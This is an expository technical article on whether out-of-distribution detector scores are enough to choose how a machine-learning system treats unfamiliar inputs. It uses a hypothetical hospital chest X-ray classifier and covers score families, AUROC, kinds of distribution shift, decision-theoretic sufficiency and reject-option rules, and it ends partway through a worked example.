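# Can an out-of-distribution detector tell a system how to treat an unfamiliar input?

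## What a detector reports and what a system can do about it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector measures how unfamiliar an input looks to a machine-learning model. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD if it comes from another. Engineers add detectors because a classifier returns one of its labels for any input, often with high confidence, but its tested accuracy holds only for inputs like those in the test set. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) surveys a large family of methods that aim to separate OOD inputs from ID ones. A deployed system must then choose a treatment: accept the model's answer, abstain, defer to a person or a larger model, repair the input, recalibrate the output, adapt the model, or collect labels and retrain.

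### Four flags in one hospital

In a hypothetical hospital, a classifier assigns each chest X-ray one label from a fixed list that includes pneumonia and "no finding". Over one winter, the hospital's monitoring software raises four flags.

The detector flags a batch of films from a newly installed scanner. The greys and the sharpness differ from before, but the lungs are the usual ones, so many of the model's answers may still be right, and if the model's outputs have drifted, software can realign them. The detector also flags the January intake, in which pneumonia has risen from 5 to 15 percent of patients. Each film resembles films in the training data, but the model's probabilities for pneumonia are now too low and can be corrected by arithmetic on the outputs. A third flag is for films of patients with a lung disease absent from the training data. None of the model's labels is right for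 these films, so a radiologist has to read them, and the developers need labelled examples before the model can cover the disease. The last flag is for a photograph of a cat uploaded by mistake. The system should discard it and ask for the right file.

COVID-19 is a recent example of an unseen disease. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used 239,235 chest radiographs that a hospital system in Ontario took before and after the disease emerged.

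The example assumes that a detector flags all four cases, which real detectors may not do. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, tested chest X-ray models on very similar inputs: unrelated images, X-rays of the wrong view or of children, and X-rays showing four conditions withheld from training. Many methods handled the unrelated images and the wrong views. On the withheld conditions, no method was significantly more accurate than guessing across all repeated trials.

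### From score to flag

A detector computes a score for an input, compares it with a threshold, and flags the input if the score falls on the unfamiliar side. Engineers often set the threshold using only in-distribution (ID) data, for example so that 95 percent of ID inputs pass. A hospital that takes 1,000 ordinary X-rays a day would then get about 50 false flags a day. Scores fall into a few families, and in each formula below a high score means the input is familiar.

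The oldest of these for deep classifiers is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier computes one number $z_k(x)$ per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The score is the largest of them:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k p(y=k\mid x),\qquad p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that the top probability a classifier assigns to any class tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ones. This makes it useful for ranking inputs, but it is a poor measure of confidence. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91 percent.

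The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, uses the overall level of the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-E(x)=T\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, usually 1. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit, so the softmax score cancels out most of the logits' overall level. Liu and colleagues compared a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of objects, with a picture of a house number. The softmax scores were 1.0 and 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. The largest logits were therefore about 11.2 and 7.1, a difference that barely appears in the softmax scores. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of ID images, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted across six OOD test sets was 51 percent with softmax and 33 percent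 with energy.

Distance in feature space is a third approach. Let $h(x)$ be the activations in the network's last hidden layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean $\mu_c$ of these features for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and scored an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

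$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x)=\max_c\,-\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The inverse covariance in the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which training images vary a lot. An input can lie far from every class cluster and still fall deep on one side of the classifier's decision boundary, where softmax confidence is high. The Mahalanobis distance detects such inputs.

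The remaining family dispenses with the classifier. Engineers train a generative model $p_\theta$ on the training images and use its log-likelihood:

$$s_{\text{lik}}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)$$

Some detectors fit a generative model to the training data and reject inputs with low likelihood, because a classifier had few examples to learn from where the density is low. This method can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such a model on CIFAR-10. Encoding held-out CIFAR-10 images took 3.46 bits per dimension, but encoding images of house numbers took only 2.39. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so a threshold on this score would reject the familiar photographs before the house numbers.

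### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually grade a detector by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random ID input:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{ID}})>s(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

In AUROC, ties count half, 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods, but it can hide differences at the threshold a hospital would use. For example, the energy score's large gain at the 95 percent setting corresponds to a rise in average AUROC from 0.909 to 0.919.

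More importantly for choosing a treatment, AUROC uses only one fact about each test input, whether it is ID or OOD. Suppose a detector scores every ordinary film 0.9 and scores new-scanner films, unseen-disease films and cats all 0.2. Its AUROC is 1, but its score doesn't help the system decide which of the OOD inputs to send to the radiologist. Now suppose the classifier handles new-scanner films well, and a second detector scores ordinary and new-scanner films 0.9, unseen-disease films 0.3 and cats 0.1. If the three OOD groups are equally common, the second detector's AUROC is only 0.83, but it is more useful because it gives different scores to the films to accept, the films to defer and the files to discard.

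AUROC also does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out that this is a weakness when the numbers of OOD and in-distribution inputs differ greatly. If one film in a hundred is OOD, and a detector flags 95 percent of the OOD films and 5 percent of the rest, about 16 percent of its flags are correct.

### Kinds of shift and their treatments

The hospital's cases are usually sorted by what has changed in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct labels $y$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives definitions of this sort. Under covariate shift, the inputs $p(x)$ change but the rule $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, as with the new scanner. Under prevalence shift, also called label shift, the class proportions $p(y)$ change but the appearance of each class, $p(x\mid y)$, does not,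 as with the winter rise in pneumonia. Under semantic shift, inputs come from a class outside the label list, as with the new disease and the cat. Under concept shift, the rule $p(y\mid x)$ itself changes, even if the inputs look the same. For example, if the hospital adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia, films once labelled positive would count as clear.

Papers do not use these terms consistently. For example, *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* classifies the arrival of COVID-19 pneumonia as concept shift, but under the definitions above it is semantic shift.

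*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) pairs the shifts common in radiology with remedies and identifies where none exists. The pairings below extend that work to unseen classes and unrelated files.

| Shift | Hospital case | Treatments that suit | Treatments that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | New scanner | Accept if accuracy holds; normalise the images; realign outputs; adapt the model | Correcting for class proportions; abstaining on every film, which wastes good answers |
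| Prevalence | Winter pneumonia | Recalibrate to the new proportions; reset the decision threshold | Repairing images; realigning outputs to last season's; abstaining film by film |
| Semantic, relevant to the task | Unseen disease | Defer to a radiologist; collect labels and add a class | Accepting; recalibrating or adapting within the old label list |
| Semantic, irrelevant | Cat photograph | Reject and ask for the right file | Deferring to a radiologist; adapting the model to it |
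| Concept | New definition of pneumonia | Relabel and retrain | Anything that relies on old labels or on unlabelled images alone |

The two semantic rows show that the kind of shift does not always determine how to treat the input. It also does not determine whether the input needs any special treatment. In chest X-ray experiments, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found that demographic shifts had smaller and more erratic effects on performance than scanner shifts did.

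In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) tested a way to correct a model's outputs on a new scanner without labels. Their method replaces each output with the value at the same rank on a reference scanner, so that the two distributions match. On mammograms from one unfamiliar scanner, this raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) from 0.295 to 0.651. On two other scanners the index barely changed, though the method largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough for the correction.

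The same remedy would be harmful in January. Suppose the hospital set its threshold to mark the top 5 percent of films as pneumonia, matching the old prevalence. When prevalence rises to 15 percent, the model rightly produces more high outputs, but alignment lowers them until only 5 percent of films exceed the threshold. Even if all of those films show pneumonia, two-thirds of the patients who have it go unmarked. A monitor that reports only that the outputs have changed would raise the same alarm for the scanner as for the seasonal rise in pneumonia.

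The correct step for prevalence shift follows from Bayes' rule. If the appearance of each class has not changed, then

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

If the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 5 to 15 percent, a film that the model rated 30 percent likely to show it is actually 59 percent likely to. Correcting for the new prevalence can work very well. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* applied a closed-form correction to a heart-disease model at a new site, without any local outcome data, and the average gap between predicted and observed rates over twelve outputs fell from 0.251 to 0.014. General-purpose recalibration is not a substitute. For example, temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant, which sharpens or softens probabilities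 but does not correct them for new class proportions. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* noted this limitation when the benign share fell from 73.9 percent in development to 52.2 percent in testing.

Yang and colleagues hold that the model should make no prediction for an unseen disease. Once someone has labelled some examples, adding the disease to the model may take little computation. Lee and colleagues added new classes to their distance-based classifier without retraining the network, by computing a mean for each new class and updating the shared covariance. Concept shift is the hardest case. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed, and expect that people may have to relabel the data.

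### One input or a batch

The January intake also differs from the other cases in that no single film in it is odd. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point for subgroup shifts, in which some groups of patients or images become more common than they were in validation. Every image still lies within the range of the original data, so a detector that scores images one at a time is unsuitable. A statistical test on a batch can detect the shift, because it checks whether two sets of images plausibly come from the same distribution. One such test trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones and checks whether it does better than chance on held-out images.

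A batch signal, by contrast, can miss a single unfamiliar input, because one cat picture among a thousand films hardly changes the batch's statistics. A positive test also doesn't identify which films caused it. Whether a signal describes one input or a whole batch therefore limits which treatments it can guide. Abstaining, deferring and rejecting apply to single inputs, whereas recalibrating and retraining change how the system handles all inputs.

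### The question once a detector has fired

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) listed robustness to distributional change as an open problem. After reviewing ways to detect that a model is unlikely to predict well, it raised the question of "what to do once the detection occurs". Asking a human is the natural response, but it may be unclear what to ask, and in urgent situations there may be no time. A system could fall back on a conservative policy, though Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that had combined such policies with OOD detection. An agent that can act could also gather more information, for example by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear clearly. They also warned that the covariate-shift assumption, on which many corrections rest, is untestable because the system has few or no correct labels after deployment. In the hospital, the new scanner's images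 alone cannot prove that the old labelling rule still applies to them.

In medical monitoring, how to respond to an alarm remains an open question. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* leaves the hospital to find the root cause and decide which corrective action to take, if any. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) ask what action is justified when monitors of a chest X-ray classifier's internal representation disagree with monitors of its outputs.

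Whether a detector's signal is enough to choose how to treat an input depends on which treatments are available, how much effort each one takes, and how harmful a wrong choice would be. Roughly, the signal is enough if knowing more about the input would not change which treatment is best. Suppose a hospital can only accept the model's answer or send the film to a radiologist, which are the two options studied in the theory of selective prediction. It doesn't need to distinguish the unseen disease from the cat, because both go to the radiologist. If it can also reject files automatically, the difference matters, and a score that gives both the same value is no longer enough. If radiologists had unlimited time, the hospital could send them every film and would need no detector. If their time is scarce and a missed pneumonia is dangerous, the hospital needs to know how likely the model is to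 be wrong on each film, which a measure of unfamiliarity may or may not track.

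## What a single score can determine in principle

Decision theory gives an exact test of whether a signal is enough for choosing a treatment. Let $L(a,x)$ be the expected loss from giving treatment $a$ to input $x$, counting both errors and effort, and let $S=\phi(X)$ be the signal that a detector computes from the input. A system that receives only the signal has to treat all inputs with the same signal value alike. The lowest average losses it can reach with the signal and with the full input are

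$$V(S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[L(a,X)\mid S\big]\Big],\qquad V(X)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a L(a,X)\Big]$$

The signal is sufficient for the decision if $V(S)=V(X)$, meaning that the best treatment chosen from the signal has the same average loss as the best treatment chosen from the full input. $V(S)$ can't be lower than $V(X)$, because the signal is computed from the input. With a finite list of treatments, the two are equal exactly when, for almost every signal value, a single treatment is best for almost all inputs with that value.

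A hospital that buys image-repair software can therefore make its detector insufficient, even though the detector itself hasn't changed. The definition takes $L$ as known, but for unfamiliar inputs engineers have to estimate it from labelled examples or assume it.

### What it costs not to know the kind

Suppose a detector gives the same score to every image in a group. Half are blurred, 30 percent belong to a new class, and 20 percent have a harmless change of style. The system can accept the model's answer, repair the image first, or abstain. A wrong answer that nobody catches has a loss of 1.

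| Kind of image | Share | Accept | Repair | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 50% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| New class | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harmless style change | 20% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With only the score, the system has to choose one treatment for the whole group. Accepting everything loses 0.60 on average, and repairing everything loses 0.37. Abstaining is the best single treatment, with a loss of $0.5\times0.4+0.3\times0.1+0.2\times0.4=0.31$. If the system knew the kind of each input, it would repair the blurred images, abstain on the new class and accept the rest, for a loss of 0.08. About three quarters of the 0.31 therefore comes from not knowing the kind.

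Without the repair option, abstaining is still the best single treatment, with a loss of 0.31. A system that knew the kind of input could do no better than abstain on the blurred images too, so its loss would fall only to 0.23. Knowing the kind therefore reduces the loss by only 0.08, compared with 0.23 when repair is available.

In this example, a longer list of treatments increases the loss from not knowing an image's kind. The same happens whenever the new treatment is not the best choice for the group as a whole, because adding it doesn't change the loss without that knowledge and can only lower the loss with it. But a treatment that works well on everything has the opposite effect. If an expert could read any flagged image at a loss of 0.05, the system would send the whole group to the expert, and knowing the kind would reduce the loss only from 0.05 to 0.04. *The Determinants of Information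 Value* (Hilton, 1981) likewise concludes that, in general, features of the decision setting have no consistent effect on the value of information.

Partial knowledge can also help, but which knowledge helps depends on the treatments. In the next table, the system has the score and a perfect answer to one yes-or-no question.

| What the system knows besides the score | Loss with repair available | Loss without repair |
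|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Whether the image is blurred | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Whether it belongs to a new class | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Whether the change is harmless | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| The exact kind | 0.08 | 0.23 |

When repair is available, a detector of new classes is almost as useful as knowing the exact kind of unfamiliar input, because the system can abstain on the new class and repair everything else. A detector of harmless changes is then the least useful of the three. Without repair, the detector of harmless changes is as useful as knowing the exact kind, while the detectors of blur and of new classes are useless because the system abstains whatever their output.

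### Ranking signals for every decision at once

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguishes two ways of ranking signals. The first is to measure what each signal is worth for one fixed decision problem, as in the tables above. The second, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, is to look for a ranking that holds for all decision problems.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, modelled a signal as a set of probability distributions over observations, one for each possible state of the world. Here the states are the kinds of input. An action is a list of losses, one per state. One signal is more informative than another if, for every set of actions, any combination of expected losses that can be reached with the second signal can also be reached with the first. This holds whenever the second signal can be imitated by adding random noise to the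 first, provided the noise does not depend on the state. Blackwell proved the converse for two states. Others later proved the general case for signals with finitely many values, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, restate the theorem in a form that is easy to apply to detectors. For signals with finitely many values, signal $V$ is at least as good as signal $S$ in every decision problem if and only if there are fixed probabilities $\lambda(s\mid v)$ such that

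$$P(S=s\mid \text{kind})=\sum_v P(V=v\mid \text{kind})\,\lambda(s\mid v)\quad\text{for every kind}$$

If a detector computes its score from a vector of measurements, the vector always satisfies this condition, so a decision maker who uses the whole vector correctly does at least as well as with the score alone. But many pairs of signals can't be ranked. For example, the detector of new classes and the detector of harmless changes can't be ranked, because each is better than the other for some list of treatments.

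Bertschinger and Rauh note that to use a signal correctly, a decision maker must know or estimate how common each state is and how the signal behaves in each. A hospital may not have this knowledge. A vector of fifty measurements is of little use to engineers who have never seen labelled examples of the shifts it might reveal.

Blackwell's 1951 paper also shows how much information a signal must contain to serve every decision. For $N$ states, it is enough to report the probability of each state given the observation, calculated as if all states were equally common beforehand. These probabilities sum to one, so $N-1$ numbers suffice, which means one number is enough for two states. If a hospital received only ordinary films and one known kind of unfamiliar film, and the losses depended only on the kind of film, one well-chosen score would be enough to choose from any list of treatments. If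 it received ordinary films, films from a new scanner, films showing an unseen disease and images of cats, it would in general need three numbers.

For a fixed list of treatments, a single number can always indicate which is best for an input. For example, a score that is 1 when the best treatment is "accept", 2 when it is "repair" and 3 when it is "abstain" is sufficient by definition. But computing this score requires knowing the losses, and it may stop being sufficient when they change. The formulas for the softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and likelihood scores include neither treatments nor losses, so nothing in their design makes them group inputs by the best treatment.

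The number of treatments also affects how engineers should compare detectors. Blackwell defined weaker rankings that compare signals only on decisions with at most $k$ actions. Bertschinger and Rauh give an example with three states in which one signal is at least as good as another for every two-action decision but not for every three-action decision. This cannot happen with two states. So a detector that performs better than another in every choice between accepting and abstaining may perform worse once repair is also an option.

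### Different shifts with the same scores

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that every out-of-distribution (OOD) detector of the usual kind fails on some distributions. Such a detector uses a statistic $\phi(x)$ to test whether a single input $x$ comes from the training distribution $P$ or from some other distribution $Q$. The proof covers any statistic, even one built from perfect knowledge of $P$, as long as $\phi(x)$ does not determine $x$ over a range of values that occurs with positive probability. For any such statistic, there is a $Q$ different from $P$ for which the test flags OOD and in-distribution inputs equally often at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

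The proof keeps the distribution of the statistic fixed and rearranges the inputs that produce each value. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane that follow a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, where the density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre. Reflecting all the points in two opposite quadrants into the other two leaves half the plane empty, but no point changes its distance from the centre, so the distribution of densities stays the same. Moving every point onto a diagonal line while preserving its distance from the centre also leaves that distribution unchanged. A detector that uses the density cannot distinguish either rearranged distribution from the original, even though a person could see the difference immediately on a plot.

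*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) extends the result from one shift to two. Under the same condition, there are two distributions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, that differ from $P$ and from each other, yet all three produce the same distribution of scores. A detector that uses only the score therefore cannot detect either shift or tell the two apart.

Their construction takes each score value $t$ in the range and splits the inputs that share it into two groups, $A_t$ and $B_t$, each with positive probability. For some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it then reduces the weight of one group in $Q_1$ and of the other in $Q_2$:

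$$q_1(x\mid t)\propto\begin{cases}\lambda\,p(x\mid t)&x\in A_t\\ p(x\mid t)&x\in B_t\end{cases}\qquad q_2(x\mid t)\propto\begin{cases}p(x\mid t)&x\in A_t\\ \lambda\,p(x\mid t)&x\in B_t\end{cases}$$

The share of inputs at each score value stays as it was, so the scores have the same distribution as before. To show that the three distributions really differ, Jaziri and colleagues average a function that equals 1 on the $A$ groups and ½ on the $B$ groups, and obtain three different results. (One of the differences in their appendix has the wrong sign, but the proof needs only that it is not zero.)

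For instance, suppose that at every score, half of a hospital's ordinary films show women and half show men. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, women make up a third of the patients under $Q_1$ and two thirds under $Q_2$, but the distribution of scores is the same under both.

The proposition proves little about the shifts that engineers worry about, because $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ in the example contain only inputs that already occur under $P$, in new proportions. Neither includes a new scanner or a new disease. The proposition shows that indistinguishable shifts exist, but it gives no reason to expect that two natural shifts, such as blur and a new class, will produce the same scores. Only experiments like those of Jaziri and colleagues can show whether they do.

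The construction is still relevant to treatment because it works from any starting distribution, including one that already contains OOD inputs. Suppose the mix of images sharing a score in the worked example changes from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 70 percent blurred, 10 percent new class and 20 percent harmless. The best single treatment is now to repair, with a loss of 0.19, compared with 0.37 for a system that continues to abstain. The distribution of scores is unchanged, so the system can't tell from the scores that the best treatment has changed.

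Jaziri and colleagues present their proposition as a limit on any method that uses a single test statistic, and they propose using a vector of statistics instead. Their method adds noise to an input at several levels, reconstructs it with a diffusion model (a generative model trained to remove noise), and measures the differences in several ways. But the proof does not depend on the statistic being a single number. It requires only groups of inputs that share a value, so it also applies to any vector that takes the same value for many inputs. Their own vector probably does, since it summarises thousands of pixel values in a much smaller set of measurements. Conversely, a single number can avoid the limit. In principle, one could interleave the digits of all the pixel values into one very long decimal from which the whole image is recoverable.

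A signal's usefulness depends on which inputs it gives the same value, and only indirectly on how many components it has. Blackwell provides the better theoretical argument for vectors. Adding measurements to a score splits groups of inputs that share a value, which cannot make decisions worse for someone who knows what the measurements imply. How much it helps depends on whether the new measurements separate inputs that need different treatments.

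Zhang and colleagues show that every statistic is powerless against some shifts, and they conclude that comparing detectors is useful only after specifying which shifts are relevant. Research on whether OOD detection can be learned also finds that learning it requires assumptions about how ID and OOD inputs differ.

### Why a density score does not measure severity

A system might use the size of a score as a guide to severity, accepting mildly unfamiliar inputs, repairing stranger ones and rejecting the strangest. For scores that estimate a probability density, Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give a reason to distrust this approach. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates that describe the input. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses the input, the density becomes

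$$p_{f(X)}\big(f(x)\big)=p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where $f$ pushes them together. Suppose a measurement $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. A reading of 0.2 has density 0.4 and a reading of 0.9 has density 1.8, so the lower reading looks more unusual. The instrument could record $x^2$ or $x^3$ instead without changing the information about the patient. If it records $x^2$, both readings have density 1. If it records $x^3$, the lower reading has density 3.3 and the higher one 0.74, so the higher reading looks more unusual.

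Le Lan and Dinh proved that if a density is positive everywhere on a convex space, a change of coordinates can give every point almost any continuous positive score as its new density. The change is continuous and invertible, and it only needs to stretch and squeeze one coordinate. They also proved that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives numerical examples in which a search for low-density points fails after a change of coordinates.

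The usual image formats are partly arbitrary, although nobody designs them to fool detectors. Le Lan and Dinh point to camera tuning, high-dynamic-range processing and downsampling. In one of their constructed examples, white pixels are rare among shades of black, and most people would call the white ones anomalies. But the shades of black occupy a volume of colour values a thousand times larger than white does, so each shade has the same density as white. A density detector with a perfect model accepts the white pixels and flags a particular dark grey.

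Zhang and colleagues dispute how far this argument applies. An input that the training distribution could never produce has density zero, whatever invertible change of coordinates is applied. They find it reasonable to assume that photographs of house numbers are such inputs for a model of CIFAR-10, since nobody would expect to draw one from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with unlimited samples. If so, the high likelihoods that Nalisnick and colleagues observed come from errors in the model, and very small errors would be enough to produce them. In one calculation by Zhang and colleagues, the training distribution is uniform over a million possible inputs, and there are ten thousand OOD inputs. A model that spreads 1 percent of the probability evenly over the OOD inputs makes each of them slightly more probable than any ID input, although its average log-likelihood on ID data worsens only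 from −13.8155 to −13.8255.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise on the images makes every input possible, so it is unsafe to assume that the two sets of photographs never overlap. Zhang and colleagues themselves call their assumption untestable. The dispute matters less than it seems for choosing a treatment, because even on Zhang and colleagues' account, a perfect density model would assign zero density to every input that the training distribution cannot produce, whether a cat or a film of an unseen disease. It would be an excellent detector but would carry no information about kind or severity.

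A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But the second density has to describe how unfamiliar inputs are distributed, so someone must specify that distribution in advance. Zhang and colleagues note that likelihood-ratio tests are optimal when the specified distribution is right and lose power against other shifts.

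Scores from classifiers have a similar weakness. The standard training loss depends only on the differences between logits. A network could add 5 to every logit for one input without changing its predicted probabilities, and the negative energy of that input would rise by 5. The energy score may still rank inputs well, as it did in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, but ordinary training does not determine what a given value means. To read severity from a score, engineers have to calibrate it against measured losses.

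### Changes that leave the inputs as they were

Under concept shift, even the full input is not enough. If the hospital adopts its stricter definition of pneumonia and nothing else changes, the distribution of films stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why monitoring without labels must miss this change. Any statistic $T(X)$ is a function of the inputs, so if the distribution of $X$ has not changed, neither has the distribution of $T(X)$. In the paper's tests of its own monitoring system in two domains, pure concept shift left every measure exactly unchanged.

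The argument applies beyond single scores, because a fixed model's predictions, its confidence and its disagreement with other fixed models are all functions of the inputs, as is any statistic of a batch, however large. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) accordingly states that label-free methods can detect only changes that affect the inputs, whether or not the labelling rule also changes.

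The difficulty remains even when the inputs visibly change. If two hospitals install the same new scanner and one also adopts the new definition, their films still have the same distribution, so every input-only signal behaves the same way in both. But only the hospital that adopted the new definition has to relabel its data and retrain.

Information from outside the inputs, such as a memo announcing the new definition or a fairly small number of new labels, can distinguish the two hospitals. If radiologists used to confirm 90 percent of the model's pneumonia findings and the new definition lowers this to 60 percent, they would confirm about 30 of 50 rechecked findings instead of 45, a drop that chance alone would almost never produce.

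## What the optimal rules for abstaining and deferring need to know

The simplest useful choice of treatments is between accepting the model's answer and refusing to give it. Decision theory gives an exact optimal rule for this choice, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) score can supply at most one of the quantities in that rule. The optimal rule for deferring to a person or another model depends on more quantities, because that person or model can also be wrong.

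### Abstaining when every input is familiar

Suppose for now that every input is in-distribution (ID). Under Chow's rule, which C. Chow published in 1970, the system abstains when its best answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Let $h(x)$ be the model's answer, $\ell$ the loss from a wrong answer and $e_1$ the cost of abstaining. The system accepts when

$$r(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell\big(y,h(x)\big)\le e_1$$

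The expected loss $r(x)$ is the conditional risk, a term that *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) also uses in its statement of the rule. If every error has a loss of 1, $r(x)$ is the probability that the answer is wrong, which is one minus the largest class probability.

The maximum softmax probability is therefore a well-founded score for ID inputs. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that it ranks inputs optimally if it equals the true chance that the answer is right. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that entropy, another common measure of uncertainty, is not the optimal score for this loss. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 on one film, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on another, it is equally likely to be wrong on both, but its prediction for the second film has higher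 entropy.

Two numbers describe how a system that can abstain performs. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those answers. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 films and has a 2 percent chance of error on each of 800, a 20 percent chance on each of 150 and a 50 percent chance on each of the last 50.

| Cost of abstaining | Films answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk |
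|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | All | 100% | 71 | 7.1% |
| 0.3 | All but the last 50 | 95% | 46 | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | The first 800 | 80% | 16 | 2.0% |

A hospital that can't assign a loss to abstaining can instead fix the coverage and minimize the selective risk. The best rule still ranks films by $r(x)$, and only the way of choosing the threshold changes. With labelled data, engineers can also compute a bound on the selective risk that holds with high probability. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with such a bound for deep networks.

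Chow's rule doesn't measure unfamiliarity, because it assumes that the class probabilities are valid for every input. They aren't valid for a film of a disease absent from the training data, since they sum to one over labels that are all wrong.

### Adding unfamiliar inputs to the rule

In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) extend Chow's rule to a stream in which a share $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD. They assign a loss of $e_1$ to refusing an ID input, as before, $e_2$ to answering an OOD input, and $e_3$ to refusing an OOD input. They assume that $e_3$ is less than $e_2$.

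The rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ is OOD. Accepting has an expected loss of $(1-\rho)\,r+\rho\,e_2$ and refusing has an expected loss of $(1-\rho)\,e_1+\rho\,e_3$. Dividing both by $1-\rho$ and rearranging shows that accepting is better when

$$r(x)+(e_2-e_3)\,\frac{\rho(x)}{1-\rho(x)}<e_1$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds $\rho/(1-\rho)$ equal the prior odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ times the likelihood ratio $g(x)=p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. The system should therefore accept when

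$$r(x)+(e_2-e_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)<e_1$$

The rule has six ingredients, and they come from different places.

| Quantity | Meaning | Where a hospital could get it |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | Loss from refusing an ID film | The price of a radiologist's time and of the delay |
| $e_2$ | Loss from answering an OOD film | The harm of a wrong label that nobody catches |
| $e_3$ | Loss from refusing an OOD film | The work that even a correct refusal causes |
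| $\pi$ | Share of OOD films in deployment | An audit of recent films, or a guess |
| $r(x)$ | Expected loss of the answer if the film is ID | The classifier's probabilities, if they are accurate |
| $g(x)$ | How much more probable the film is under the OOD distribution | A detector, if its score approximates this ratio |

The three costs and the prior $\pi$ matter as much as the measurements do, but the detector provides none of them. Let $e_1=0.3$, $e_2=1$, $e_3=0$ and $\pi=0.1$, so that the weight on $g$ is one ninth, and consider two films.

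| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional risk $r$ | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio $g$ | 0.09 | 3.06 |
| Weighted ratio, $g/9$ | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Combined score | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Expected loss if accepted | 0.356 | 0.269 |
| Expected loss if refused | 0.297 | 0.224 |
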